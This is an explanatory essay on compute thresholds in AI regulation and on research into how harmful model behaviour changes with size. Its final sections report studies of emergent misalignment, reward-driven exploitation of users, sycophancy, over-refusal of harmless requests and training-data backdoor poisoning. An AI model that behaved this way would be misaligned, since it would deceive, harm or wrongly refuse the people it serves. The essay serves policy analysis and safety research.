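# Compute thresholds in AI regulation when risk does not rise steadily with scale

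## What a compute threshold is and which laws use one

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law presumes or declares that an artificial intelligence (AI) model needs stricter treatment. In training, a developer runs very large quantities of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. The European Union, South Korea and the US states of California, New York and Illinois have written compute thresholds into law, and members of the US Congress have proposed a federal one.

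Lawmakers worry that a powerful model might help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control. Those dangers are hard to measure, so lawmakers use training compute, which is much easier to measure, as a proxy.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote speed in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP but measures a different quantity. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, by the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP per second corresponds to the car's speed. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, otherwise a detailed guide,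 mistakenly gives the Korean threshold in operations per second, while Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) correctly gives it as a cumulative total.

For a language model, a developer can estimate that total from two numbers chosen before training starts:

C = 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about 4. The formula leaves out some smaller computations, and if a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, N counts only those.

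Three cases, with the sizes of Meta's downloadable Llama 3.1 models, show where the legal lines fall:

| Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (C) | As a share of 10²⁵ | As a share of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 7% | 0.7% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 63% | 6% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 380% | 38% |

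The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and only the largest of the three models crosses it. None reaches 10²⁶, the threshold in the other laws. Parameters and tokens count equally in the formula, so a small model could in principle cross a threshold by training on more data. In practice, though, a FLOP threshold works much like a threshold on size, because the 8-billion-parameter model would need about 208 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵, nearly fourteen times the number in the table, and ten times that to reach 10²⁶.

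Someone who knows the hardware can also calculate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the fraction of that speed they achieve, and the running time. Ten thousand chips rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that rate for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

There is less agreement on which compute to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data, and leave out trial runs and later adjustments. The EU AI Act counts compute from all work meant to enhance a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data) and generating synthetic data. California counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not list synthetic data. A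 model near a threshold could therefore be above or below it depending on which definition applies.

### Where 10²⁶ came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, contained the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It directed US agencies to require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, their safety measures and the results of red-teaming (tests in which people try to make a model misbehave). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³.

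No model had crossed 10²⁶ at the time. The figure was roughly five times the compute used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Michelle Lopes Maldonado argues in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the definitions based on it have no strong technical basis. Under the order, the figure was interim, and the Secretary of Commerce was to revise it. President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, but California legislators kept using the threshold. They had included it in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, and they included it the following year in a bill that became law. By then, xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had crossed the threshold.

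### The thresholds now in force or proposed

California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

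New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally included a $100 million minimum for the cost of compute and a clause covering distilled models. Legislators removed both in March 2026. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definitions almost word for word. It also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

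Illinois used the same definition in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The act made Illinois the first state to require outside safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, included a compute threshold of 10²⁶ in their discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the state laws and finds one notable change in who is covered, which is that none of the frontier duties would apply to a developer unless it had more than $50 million in revenue. The draft would also block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, which probably means the three above. On July 23,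 2026, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill from the same framework, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill keeps the 10²⁶ threshold.

The EU's lower figure dates from the AI Act of 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act that July, postponing the duties on high-risk AI systems among other changes. A month later, Maldonado still gave the threshold as 10²⁵.

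| Law or proposal | Threshold | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption the developer can rebut | In force | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; ensure cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 | All frontier developers: a public transparency report with each new model; critical safety incidents reported within 15 days. Above $500 million in yearly revenue: a published safety framework the developer must follow, public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, and regular summaries to the state of risks from internal use |
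| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, but incidents reported within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also an ownership disclosure and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, but incidents reported within 72 hours. Above $500 million: also a yearly independent audit, from 2028 in the Senate's engrossed text |
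| Great American AI Act | More than 10²⁶, for developers with over $50 million in revenue | Discussion draft | Transparency reports; incidents reported within 15 days. Above $500 million: a published safety framework and audits by licensed independent verifiers |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, with two further conditions | In force since January 22, 2026 | A risk-management programme covering the model's whole life; an incident-response system; incidents reported to the science ministry within 24 hours |

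The laws differ in their incident deadlines, but they differ more in how much they depend on the compute threshold. In California and New York, a foundation model is a frontier model only if it is above 10²⁶, and every foundation model above that threshold counts. Neither statute lets an official reclassify a single model on other evidence. In the EU, a model above 10²⁵ is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other criteria. According to Eichen, South Korea's safety duties apply to a model above 10²⁶ only if it is also state of the art and could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A model above 10²⁶ that has fallen behind its rivals would therefore be exempt from those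 duties in South Korea but would still be a frontier model in California.

For models under the line, SB 53 only encourages frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. It does not oblige them to.

### The case for counting compute

The main argument for using compute starts from scaling laws, which describe how a model's error rate falls smoothly as developers add training compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities also improve, but less predictably. For example, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic tests, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP. According to the argument, more capable models can do more harm if misused, so compute gives a rough early indication of risk. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it generally ends up with a weaker model.

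There are also good administrative arguments for compute thresholds. Compute is a simple count of operations that can be compared across different hardware. Developers know the approximate figure before training begins and can plan for the law, whereas capability tests come after the money is spent, and competent evaluators may disagree about the results. Outsiders can check the figure because cloud providers already bill customers by the chip-hour. A high threshold also spares small companies and universities, since few of them can pay for a run that large. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, and outside estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra range from $70 million to $290 million. California's legislature evidently shares these priorities, since it requires the yearly review of its definitions to weigh early determination,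 simplicity and outside verifiability. The California Department of Technology must complete the first review by January 1, 2027.

Only the argument from scaling laws links compute to danger. The administrative arguments would support a threshold on a developer's electricity bill almost as well.

Defenders of compute thresholds concede much of this. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call training compute the most suitable metric currently available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny, but also "an imperfect proxy for risk". They think a threshold should not by itself determine which safety measures a developer must take. It should lead to notification, model evaluations and risk assessments, whose results can inform that choice. The Institute for Law & AI article likewise describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and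 it includes some cases that a threshold handles badly. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool for designing molecules, to look for the most toxic candidates instead of the least, it produced tens of thousands in under six hours, including known biochemical agents. Specialised models like this use far too little compute to reach a general threshold. The article also cites estimates that improvements made after training, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, can add as much capability as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute.

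### What the filter assumes

When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, errors about models above the line do little harm. If a large model is harmless, its developer loses some time and money on an evaluation that finds little. Errors below the line are harder to correct, because most of these laws don't require anyone to examine those models further. The filter therefore works only if the models it lets through are generally less risky than the ones it stops, and a single compute figure can achieve that only if risk tends to rise with training compute. The rise need not be monotonic (free of any reversals), because the filter would still work with a few exceptions, but it would fail if a whole class of riskier models fell below the line.

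Whether risk rises steadily with scale depends on what "risk" means. Hazard is the harm a model could do, or help someone do, in a single use. Exposure is how many people use the model, how often, and with what safeguards. Expected harm is the average harm from the model over a given period, which depends on both hazard and exposure. A more hazardous model can therefore have lower expected harm. If two models have the same safeguards, and one does ten times as much harm per use but is used a thousandth as much, its expected harm is a hundredth of the other's.

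The scaling argument concerns hazard, since it links compute to capability and capability to what a single user could do. The formula C = 6 × N × D does not include exposure, which may even fall as compute rises because larger models cost more to run. Generating a token takes roughly 2 × N operations, so the 8-billion-parameter model in the first table needs about a fiftieth of the computation per token that the 405-billion one does, which makes it much cheaper to offer widely.

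The state laws mostly avoid this difficulty by targeting extreme hazards. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve fifty casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, so small harms spread across millions of conversations don't qualify, however large their total. The Great American AI Act draft drops the single-incident wording, so the amount of use could matter under its definition. California's legislators did not treat the link between compute and catastrophic risk as permanent. In SB 53's opening findings, they warn that foundation models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

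## How a single cut-off fails when risk does not rise with compute

A compute threshold sorts models into two groups, so it can leave out a risky model or catch a harmless one. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer from an AI developer with a stake in the outcome, warns of both errors. Some of these errors are unavoidable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the governor's request, points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold draws a sharp line. California imposes duties for a model trained with 1.01 × 10²⁶ FLOP but not for a nearly identical one trained with 0.99 × 10²⁶.

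Raising a compute threshold exempts more models that are risky, while lowering it covers more that are harmless. Lawmakers can look for the best trade-off between these two errors if risk rises with compute, but there may be no good threshold if it doesn't.

### Noise, drift and peaks

Critics of compute thresholds often conflate three complaints. Compute may be a noisy proxy for risk, so that many models are more or less dangerous than their compute suggests. The proxy may drift, so that the same amount of compute implies a different level of risk each year. Or risk may peak at an intermediate amount of compute and fall after that. Moving the threshold can correct for drift, at least for a while, but it can't remove noise or separate the models at a peak from less risky models that used more compute.

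The noise comes from three imperfect correlations in the scaling argument: between compute and error rate, error rate and capability, and capability and risk. Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though for some of these the usual pattern returned with further scaling. Risk also depends on how many people want to do harm and how well society can defend itself. If each of the three correlations were 0.8 and their errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Any threshold would then miss some risky models and catch some harmless ones, and moving it would reduce one error only by increasing the other. A threshold is still somewhat useful, because the models above it are riskier on average than those below.

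Drift happens because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the yearly factor at 3 to 60. At a factor of 3, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Extra training after the main run may add to the drift. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* raises the possibility that a model could use a fraction of the threshold compute and still far exceed the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

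A regulator can answer drift by lowering the threshold, but there are also reasons to raise it or to lower it more slowly. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms and cheaper chips bring more small developers within reach of any given threshold, which is an argument for raising it. They also think society may get better at defending itself, which would make a given capability less dangerous and let the threshold fall more slowly than the compute needed to reach that capability. The European Commission, which can amend the EU's threshold, faces pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, even though tens of models were about to cross the line. Lowering the threshold also stops working at some point. If a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically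 dangerous model, as *The Closing Window* imagines, regulating by compute would probably be infeasible.

If risk peaks at some level of compute, the riskiest models lie in a band with less risky models on both sides. A single threshold cannot isolate that band, because it catches every model above it. A threshold below the band catches the riskiest models along with every larger, safer one, while a threshold above the band misses the riskiest models. These errors are systematic, unlike those from noise. When the threshold is above the peak, the models it catches can be less risky on average than the ones it misses, in which case regulators would do better to pick models at random.

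### An example with invented numbers

Whether there is a peak depends on what counts as harm. A model's expected harm over a year has two parts:

Expected yearly harm = (uses × chance of harm per use × damage) + (chance of a catastrophe × its damage)

The first part covers everyday harm, such as bad advice or help with a small fraud, and the second covers rare disasters. The following example uses three imaginary models with invented numbers and leaves out disasters for now.

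| Model | Training compute | Uses a year | Chance of harm per use | Damage per harmful use | Expected yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 billion | 2 in a million | $1,000 | $10 million |
| B | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 billion | 1 in a million | $2,000 | $40 million |
| C | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | $5,000 | $5 million |

Model A, for example, causes harm 10,000 times a year, and each incident costs $1,000. Model C causes more damage per incident but has far fewer incidents. Only measurements on real models of different sizes can show whether this pattern is realistic.

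The curve peaks at B. A threshold at 10²⁶ covers only C, the least harmful of the three, which accounts for $5 million of the $55 million total, or 9%. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ would also cover only C.

Suppose C also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. That adds $1 billion to C's expected harm, raising it to $1.005 billion, about 25 times B's. The curve rises with compute again, and the threshold at 10²⁶ covers 95% of the total.

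The result is very sensitive to C's yearly chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure. C overtakes B once that chance exceeds about 1 in 29,000. Two people who agree on every other figure could still draw curves of different shapes if one puts the chance at one in a thousand and the other at one in a million. Heim and Koessler call risk estimates for general-purpose AI "extremely hard to do well", because there is little historical data and a very large number of possible scenarios. The result also depends on C alone having the catastrophe term. If B had the same 1-in-1,000 chance, its expected harm would be $1.04 billion, slightly more than C's. So the curve rises again only if the chance of catastrophe rises with compute, as the argument from scaling laws implies.

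The shape of the curve therefore depends on which harms a law is meant to prevent. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes nearly everything in the first part of the formula, so its legislators can reasonably assume that risk rises with compute if they accept the scaling argument. Legislators writing a law against fraud or bad medical advice would have to account for the peak. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing what to measure based on the law's purpose. They suggest sorting models by test results if the aim is to discourage misuse of dangerous capabilities, and by a measure of impact, such as the number of users, if the concern is harm from wide adoption.

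Many harms have little to do with large training runs. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* points to systems that used little compute but did significant harm in policing, welfare and employment long before today's large models. Heim and Koessler would not use a compute threshold for those cases. They would handle discrimination mainly through rules on how people apply AI, and copyright and privacy through rules on all general-purpose models.

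### Lowering the line, or regulating only the middle

Since B does the most everyday harm, an obvious response is to lower the threshold until it covers B. How serious a drawback this has depends on how many other models the lower threshold would also cover. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that there were about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 2 above 10²⁶ in April 2025. A month later, Epoch AI counted at least 324 models likely above 10²³. The table compares those counts with the share of harm that each threshold would cover in the invented example.

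| Threshold | Real models above it, spring 2025 | Imaginary models caught | Share of everyday harm | Share including the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 2 | C | 9% | 95% |
| 10²⁵ | About 30 | C | 9% | 95% |
| 10²⁴ | Between 30 and 324 | B, C | 82% | 99% |
| 10²³ | At least 324 | A, B, C | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the cut-off to 10²⁴ covers B with a moderate added burden. Many smaller models stay below it, including most of the downloadable ones, at least on older figures. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 38 downloadable models above 10²³, 86% of them below 10²⁴.

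Setting the cut-off low enough to cover A is much harder. Rahman and colleagues had found 81 confirmed and 86 possible models above 10²³ in April 2024, so the count roughly doubled in fourteen months. The count also leaves out variants made by further training an existing model. With ten variants for each of the 324 models, a regulator would have more than 3,000 to deal with. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, training B would cost about $3.5 million and training A about $210,000, so the same fixed cost of testing would be about seventeen times as large relative to A's training cost. Covering A would bring in only the last 18% of the everyday harm.

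A legislature could instead regulate only a middle band, say from 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This fits the peaked curve, but it would reward developers for training larger models. B's developer could leave the band by spending about $3.5 million more to double the model's training compute, and would probably get a more capable model too. Under an ordinary threshold, a developer who wants to stay exempt generally has to give up some capability. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* observes that compute is a cost for developers even without regulation, which gives them a reason to use less of it. A middle band would weaken that incentive.

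The band would also exempt C, the only model with a catastrophe term. Adding separate duties for the largest models would fix both problems, but it would create a low threshold with two tiers, and the regulator would again have to deal with thousands of small models.

### Hooker's argument and the two-stage reply

Hooker (2024) describes the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She wrote the essay while heading Cohere For AI, the research arm of the company behind the primer.

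Her evidence for change is that small models were improving quickly. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in compute was smaller but still large. Rahman and colleagues estimate that Falcon took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five times what the formula gives for Llama-3 8B.

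Scaling laws predict particular abilities much less reliably than the overall error rate, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been erratic. Hooker concludes that nobody can say at what scale a dangerous ability will emerge, and that none of the regulations justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP over some other number. She adds that FLOP doesn't measure safety training, so a compute threshold treats two models trained with the same compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training.

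This is good evidence of noise and drift, but it does not establish a peak in risk. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, summarises Hooker as finding the link between compute and risk "neither stable nor monotonic", but "monotonic" is Ansari's word. Hooker reports that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data. She objects that these trends already appear far below 10²⁵ FLOP, in models that the thresholds exempt. For those two harms, her evidence favours a lower threshold.

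Hooker proposes replacing the fixed threshold with a relative one, much as the EU sets its poverty line at 60% of median income. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. This would keep their workload steady. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 models a year would exceed a threshold tied to the largest training run, whereas 103 to 306 models would exceed a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

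A relative threshold would not keep the level of risk steady if compute dominated the ranking. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. If the threshold rose at that rate while algorithms became 1.8 times as efficient, a model just below the new threshold would be about as capable as one trained a year earlier with seven times the compute of the old threshold. A relative threshold based on compute alone is also still a single cut-off, so it would handle a peak in risk no better than a fixed one. Hooker's index could handle a peak if it included measures such as test results or number of users.

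Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of a threshold, which they think should only select models for a closer look. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion piece from an AI news site, describes this as a two-stage system, in which developers test every model above the threshold for dangerous capabilities and the government restricts only those that fail. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter and says it should never decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Transformer argues that without the filter, developers would have to run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and the cost would put many startups out of business.

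The second test can clear harmless models above the threshold, but it cannot catch risky ones below it because they are never tested. The share of risk that a two-stage system finds is the share above the threshold multiplied by the share of that risk the tests detect, so even perfect tests cannot find more than the share above the threshold. In the invented example, that limit is 9% for everyday harm and 95% once C's catastrophe term is included. Transformer agrees that compute thresholds are poorly suited to problems like racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery, but defends them for "anticipated" risks, such as help with a bioweapon, which it expects to appear first in models that use unprecedented amounts of compute.

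That expectation is plausible, but a dangerous ability that appears first in the largest models will later appear in models trained with less compute. Suppose C's ability takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, developers could reproduce the ability with 10²⁶ FLOP after one year, and with B's 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP after a little under four. If it falls sixtyfold a year, they could do so after about three months and one year, respectively. Transformer expressly does not address what to do then. If the threshold stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody would have to run the second test on later models that had the ability but were trained with less compute than that.

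## How harmful behaviour changes with model size

The three imaginary models became less likely to cause harm in a given use as their training compute rose. Researchers have tested whether real language models follow that pattern, for behaviours ranging from false answers to flattery. Some behaviours get worse with size, some improve, some barely change, and a few reverse direction at intermediate sizes. The direction often depends on the test and on how the developer trained the models.

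Two models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too. Different companies may have trained them, a year apart, on different data and with different post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into an assistant). If a researcher compares a dozen unrelated models and the mid-size ones behave worst, the cause may be that one company's mid-size model had poor safety training. Models from one family, released together and trained the same way, give much better evidence about the effect of size. Most studies also report size as a number of parameters, whereas the laws set their thresholds in training compute, and the two measures can rank models differently.

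### Behaviours that get worse with size

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov et al., 2023) describes the 11 winners among 99 entries and reports how models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and others performed on them. Most of these models were trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. One task asked for a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead. Another task inserted "not" into multiple-choice questions. Small models guessed, while larger ones tended to pick the answer to the original question.

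McKenzie and colleagues suggest several causes, including that a better text predictor is more likely to repeat familiar phrases and common human mistakes. They also collected earlier results closer to real harm. In these, larger models produced more toxic text, as Hooker also reports, and repeated more popular misconceptions. Models ten times as large also memorised about 19% more of their training data, which can include personal information. But the organisers awarded no grand or second prizes, partly because many entries did not show that failing the task had serious real-world consequences.

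False answers have a more obvious link to harm. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on arithmetic, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. Answers were sorted into correct, incorrect and avoidant (declining the question or failing to address it). Among models with known compute, from 6 × 10²⁰ to 8 × 10²³ FLOP, larger ones gave more correct answers and fewer avoidant ones. Incorrect answers did not become rarer, and in models without post-training they became considerably more common. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones as right, so the errors could plausibly mislead users.

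Post-training also had a large effect. Zhou and colleagues compared nine pairs of models that differed only in whether they had been post-trained, and the post-trained versions avoided far fewer questions and gave far more wrong answers. Developers had usually penalised hedging, so the pattern may reflect their aims at the time more than any general effect of model size.

A later result also seems to favour small models, but the choice of problems guaranteed them some advantage. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), the researchers picked 115 problems out of 1,485 because small models did better on them. Models with up to 10 billion parameters answered 66.1% of the 115 correctly, against 41.5% for models with at least 70 billion.

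Fine-tuning can also go wrong in ways that depend on model size. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues (2025) reported producing it in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, but it may still be stronger in large ones. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each on insecure code and another on secure code, then compared how the two completed 240 neutral sentences. The difference tended to grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.67. Only two of the 12 open-weight models, both above 200 billion parameters, showed it in both runs. With reckless medical advice instead of code,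 the correlation rose to 0.90.

The effect also depended on factors other than size. It was strongest in DeepSeek-V3.1, where the difference averaged 3.74 points on a ten-point scale. The difference averaged 1.82 in the base version, which has the same number of parameters but no post-training. Parameter count is also a poor guide to compute here. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training it on roughly 15 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Llama 3.1 70B took nearly twice as much compute but showed the effect in only one of two runs. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most susceptible open-weight model, is therefore well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

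It is also unclear how much harm these scores represent. *Position* (2026), a critique of this kind of experiment, fine-tuned models on two sets of harmless preferences, one aesthetic and one scatological. Under a common scoring method, 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment that used insecure code.

Three further results point upwards, with reservations:

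- In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, on their own outputs. The increase in misalignment rose steadily with size. Smaller models complied with more harmful requests to begin with, though, so a larger increase need not mean a worse final model.
- *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) reports that larger open models wrote more code with security flaws when the request was vague. When it was precise, size made little difference. The comparison mixes model families, so it cannot separate size from training.
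- *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found larger models more vulnerable to attack in most open families, but no consistent relationship between size and safety overall.

### Behaviours that improve with size

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, usually falls as models grow. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were less likely to give up a correct answer when the user argued for a wrong one. *SycoPhantasy* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.96 between size and sycophancy in small models that process images and text, but only on a narrow task that involved scoring fantasy characters.

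Training also affects sycophancy. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance to sycophancy grew with size in Qwen models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. But two 4-billion-parameter models from different generations scored 13.1 and 6.4 on its measure of resistance, and the better one nearly matched a 7-billion-parameter model from an older generation, which scored 13.7.

Small models that carry out tasks by calling software tools, known as agents, also tend to repeat a call that has just failed. According to *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), this problem is milder in the larger models of a family. A line fitted to all the models shows the problem reaching zero at about 38 billion parameters, but that point ranges from 20 billion to 79 billion depending on which model is left out. Many claims about where a trend ends or reverses are based on similarly few models.

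When harmful behaviour falls steadily with model size, every compute threshold selects the models that least need scrutiny, which makes thresholds even less useful than when the behaviour peaks at an intermediate size. A legislator worried mainly about sycophancy would have little reason to use a compute threshold.

However, the relationship between size and harmful behaviour is too inconsistent to justify a rule that treats smaller models as riskier. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared Google's larger Gemini Pro models with the smaller Flash ones. In generation 2.5, Pro was more sycophantic, with an average score of 1.94 against Flash's 1.71. In generation 3.0, both scores fell, but Pro's fell further, to 1.46 against Flash's 1.53. *SyPS* (2026) measured how strongly social cues in a prompt affect a model's answers. The effect was weakest in the largest model, which had 70 billion parameters,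 but varied widely among models with 7 billion to 14 billion.

Measures of similar behaviour can also move in opposite directions as models grow. *Investigating VLM Hallucination from a Cognitive Psychology Perspective* (2025) found that, in models that process images, total sycophancy mostly rose with size while deference to authority mostly fell.

Small models sometimes avoid a harmful behaviour only because they lack the skill it requires. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems along with wrong hints. GPT-3.5 adopted the hint in none of 100 problems, while the far more capable GPT-5.1 adopted it in 8. But on easier problems, GPT-3.5 adopted the hint 24% to 32% of the time. The paper's explanation is that a model needs some skill to construct a plausible argument for a wrong answer. The two models are also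 years apart, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that the relationship between model size and harmful behaviour depends on the test. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train 11 models in three simulated settings where harmful behaviour could earn a reward. Larger models tended to exploit users harmfully less often in a therapy setting (rank correlation −0.84), but more often in settings involving advice on actions and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72). Differences between model families cannot explain the reversal, because all three settings used the same 11 models.

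### Where size makes little difference

The best-controlled experiment on any of these behaviours found that an attacker needs to plant about the same number of malicious documents in a model's training data whatever the model's size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, reported the result in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The malicious documents were meant to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, and the behaviour in this case was writing gibberish.

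At every size, 250 documents were enough to poison the model, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison. If the number of documents is constant instead, an attacker needs no more of them for a large model than for a small one, and has more places to plant them because the large model's developer collects more data.

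Souly and colleagues trained every model the same way, so differences in model family or release date cannot explain the result. But their largest model, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, took only about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, a five-hundredth of the EU's threshold. Gibberish is also more a nuisance than a danger, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training.

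How often a model refuses requests depends more on its developer than on its size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measured how often models refused harmless requests and complied with harmful ones. Both rates varied less within a model family than between families, even when a family spanned several sizes and generations. Falcon and Jais models refused often, while Qwen models rarely refused harmless requests. This is probably because developers tend to reuse their approach to safety training.

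### Abilities that rise with scale

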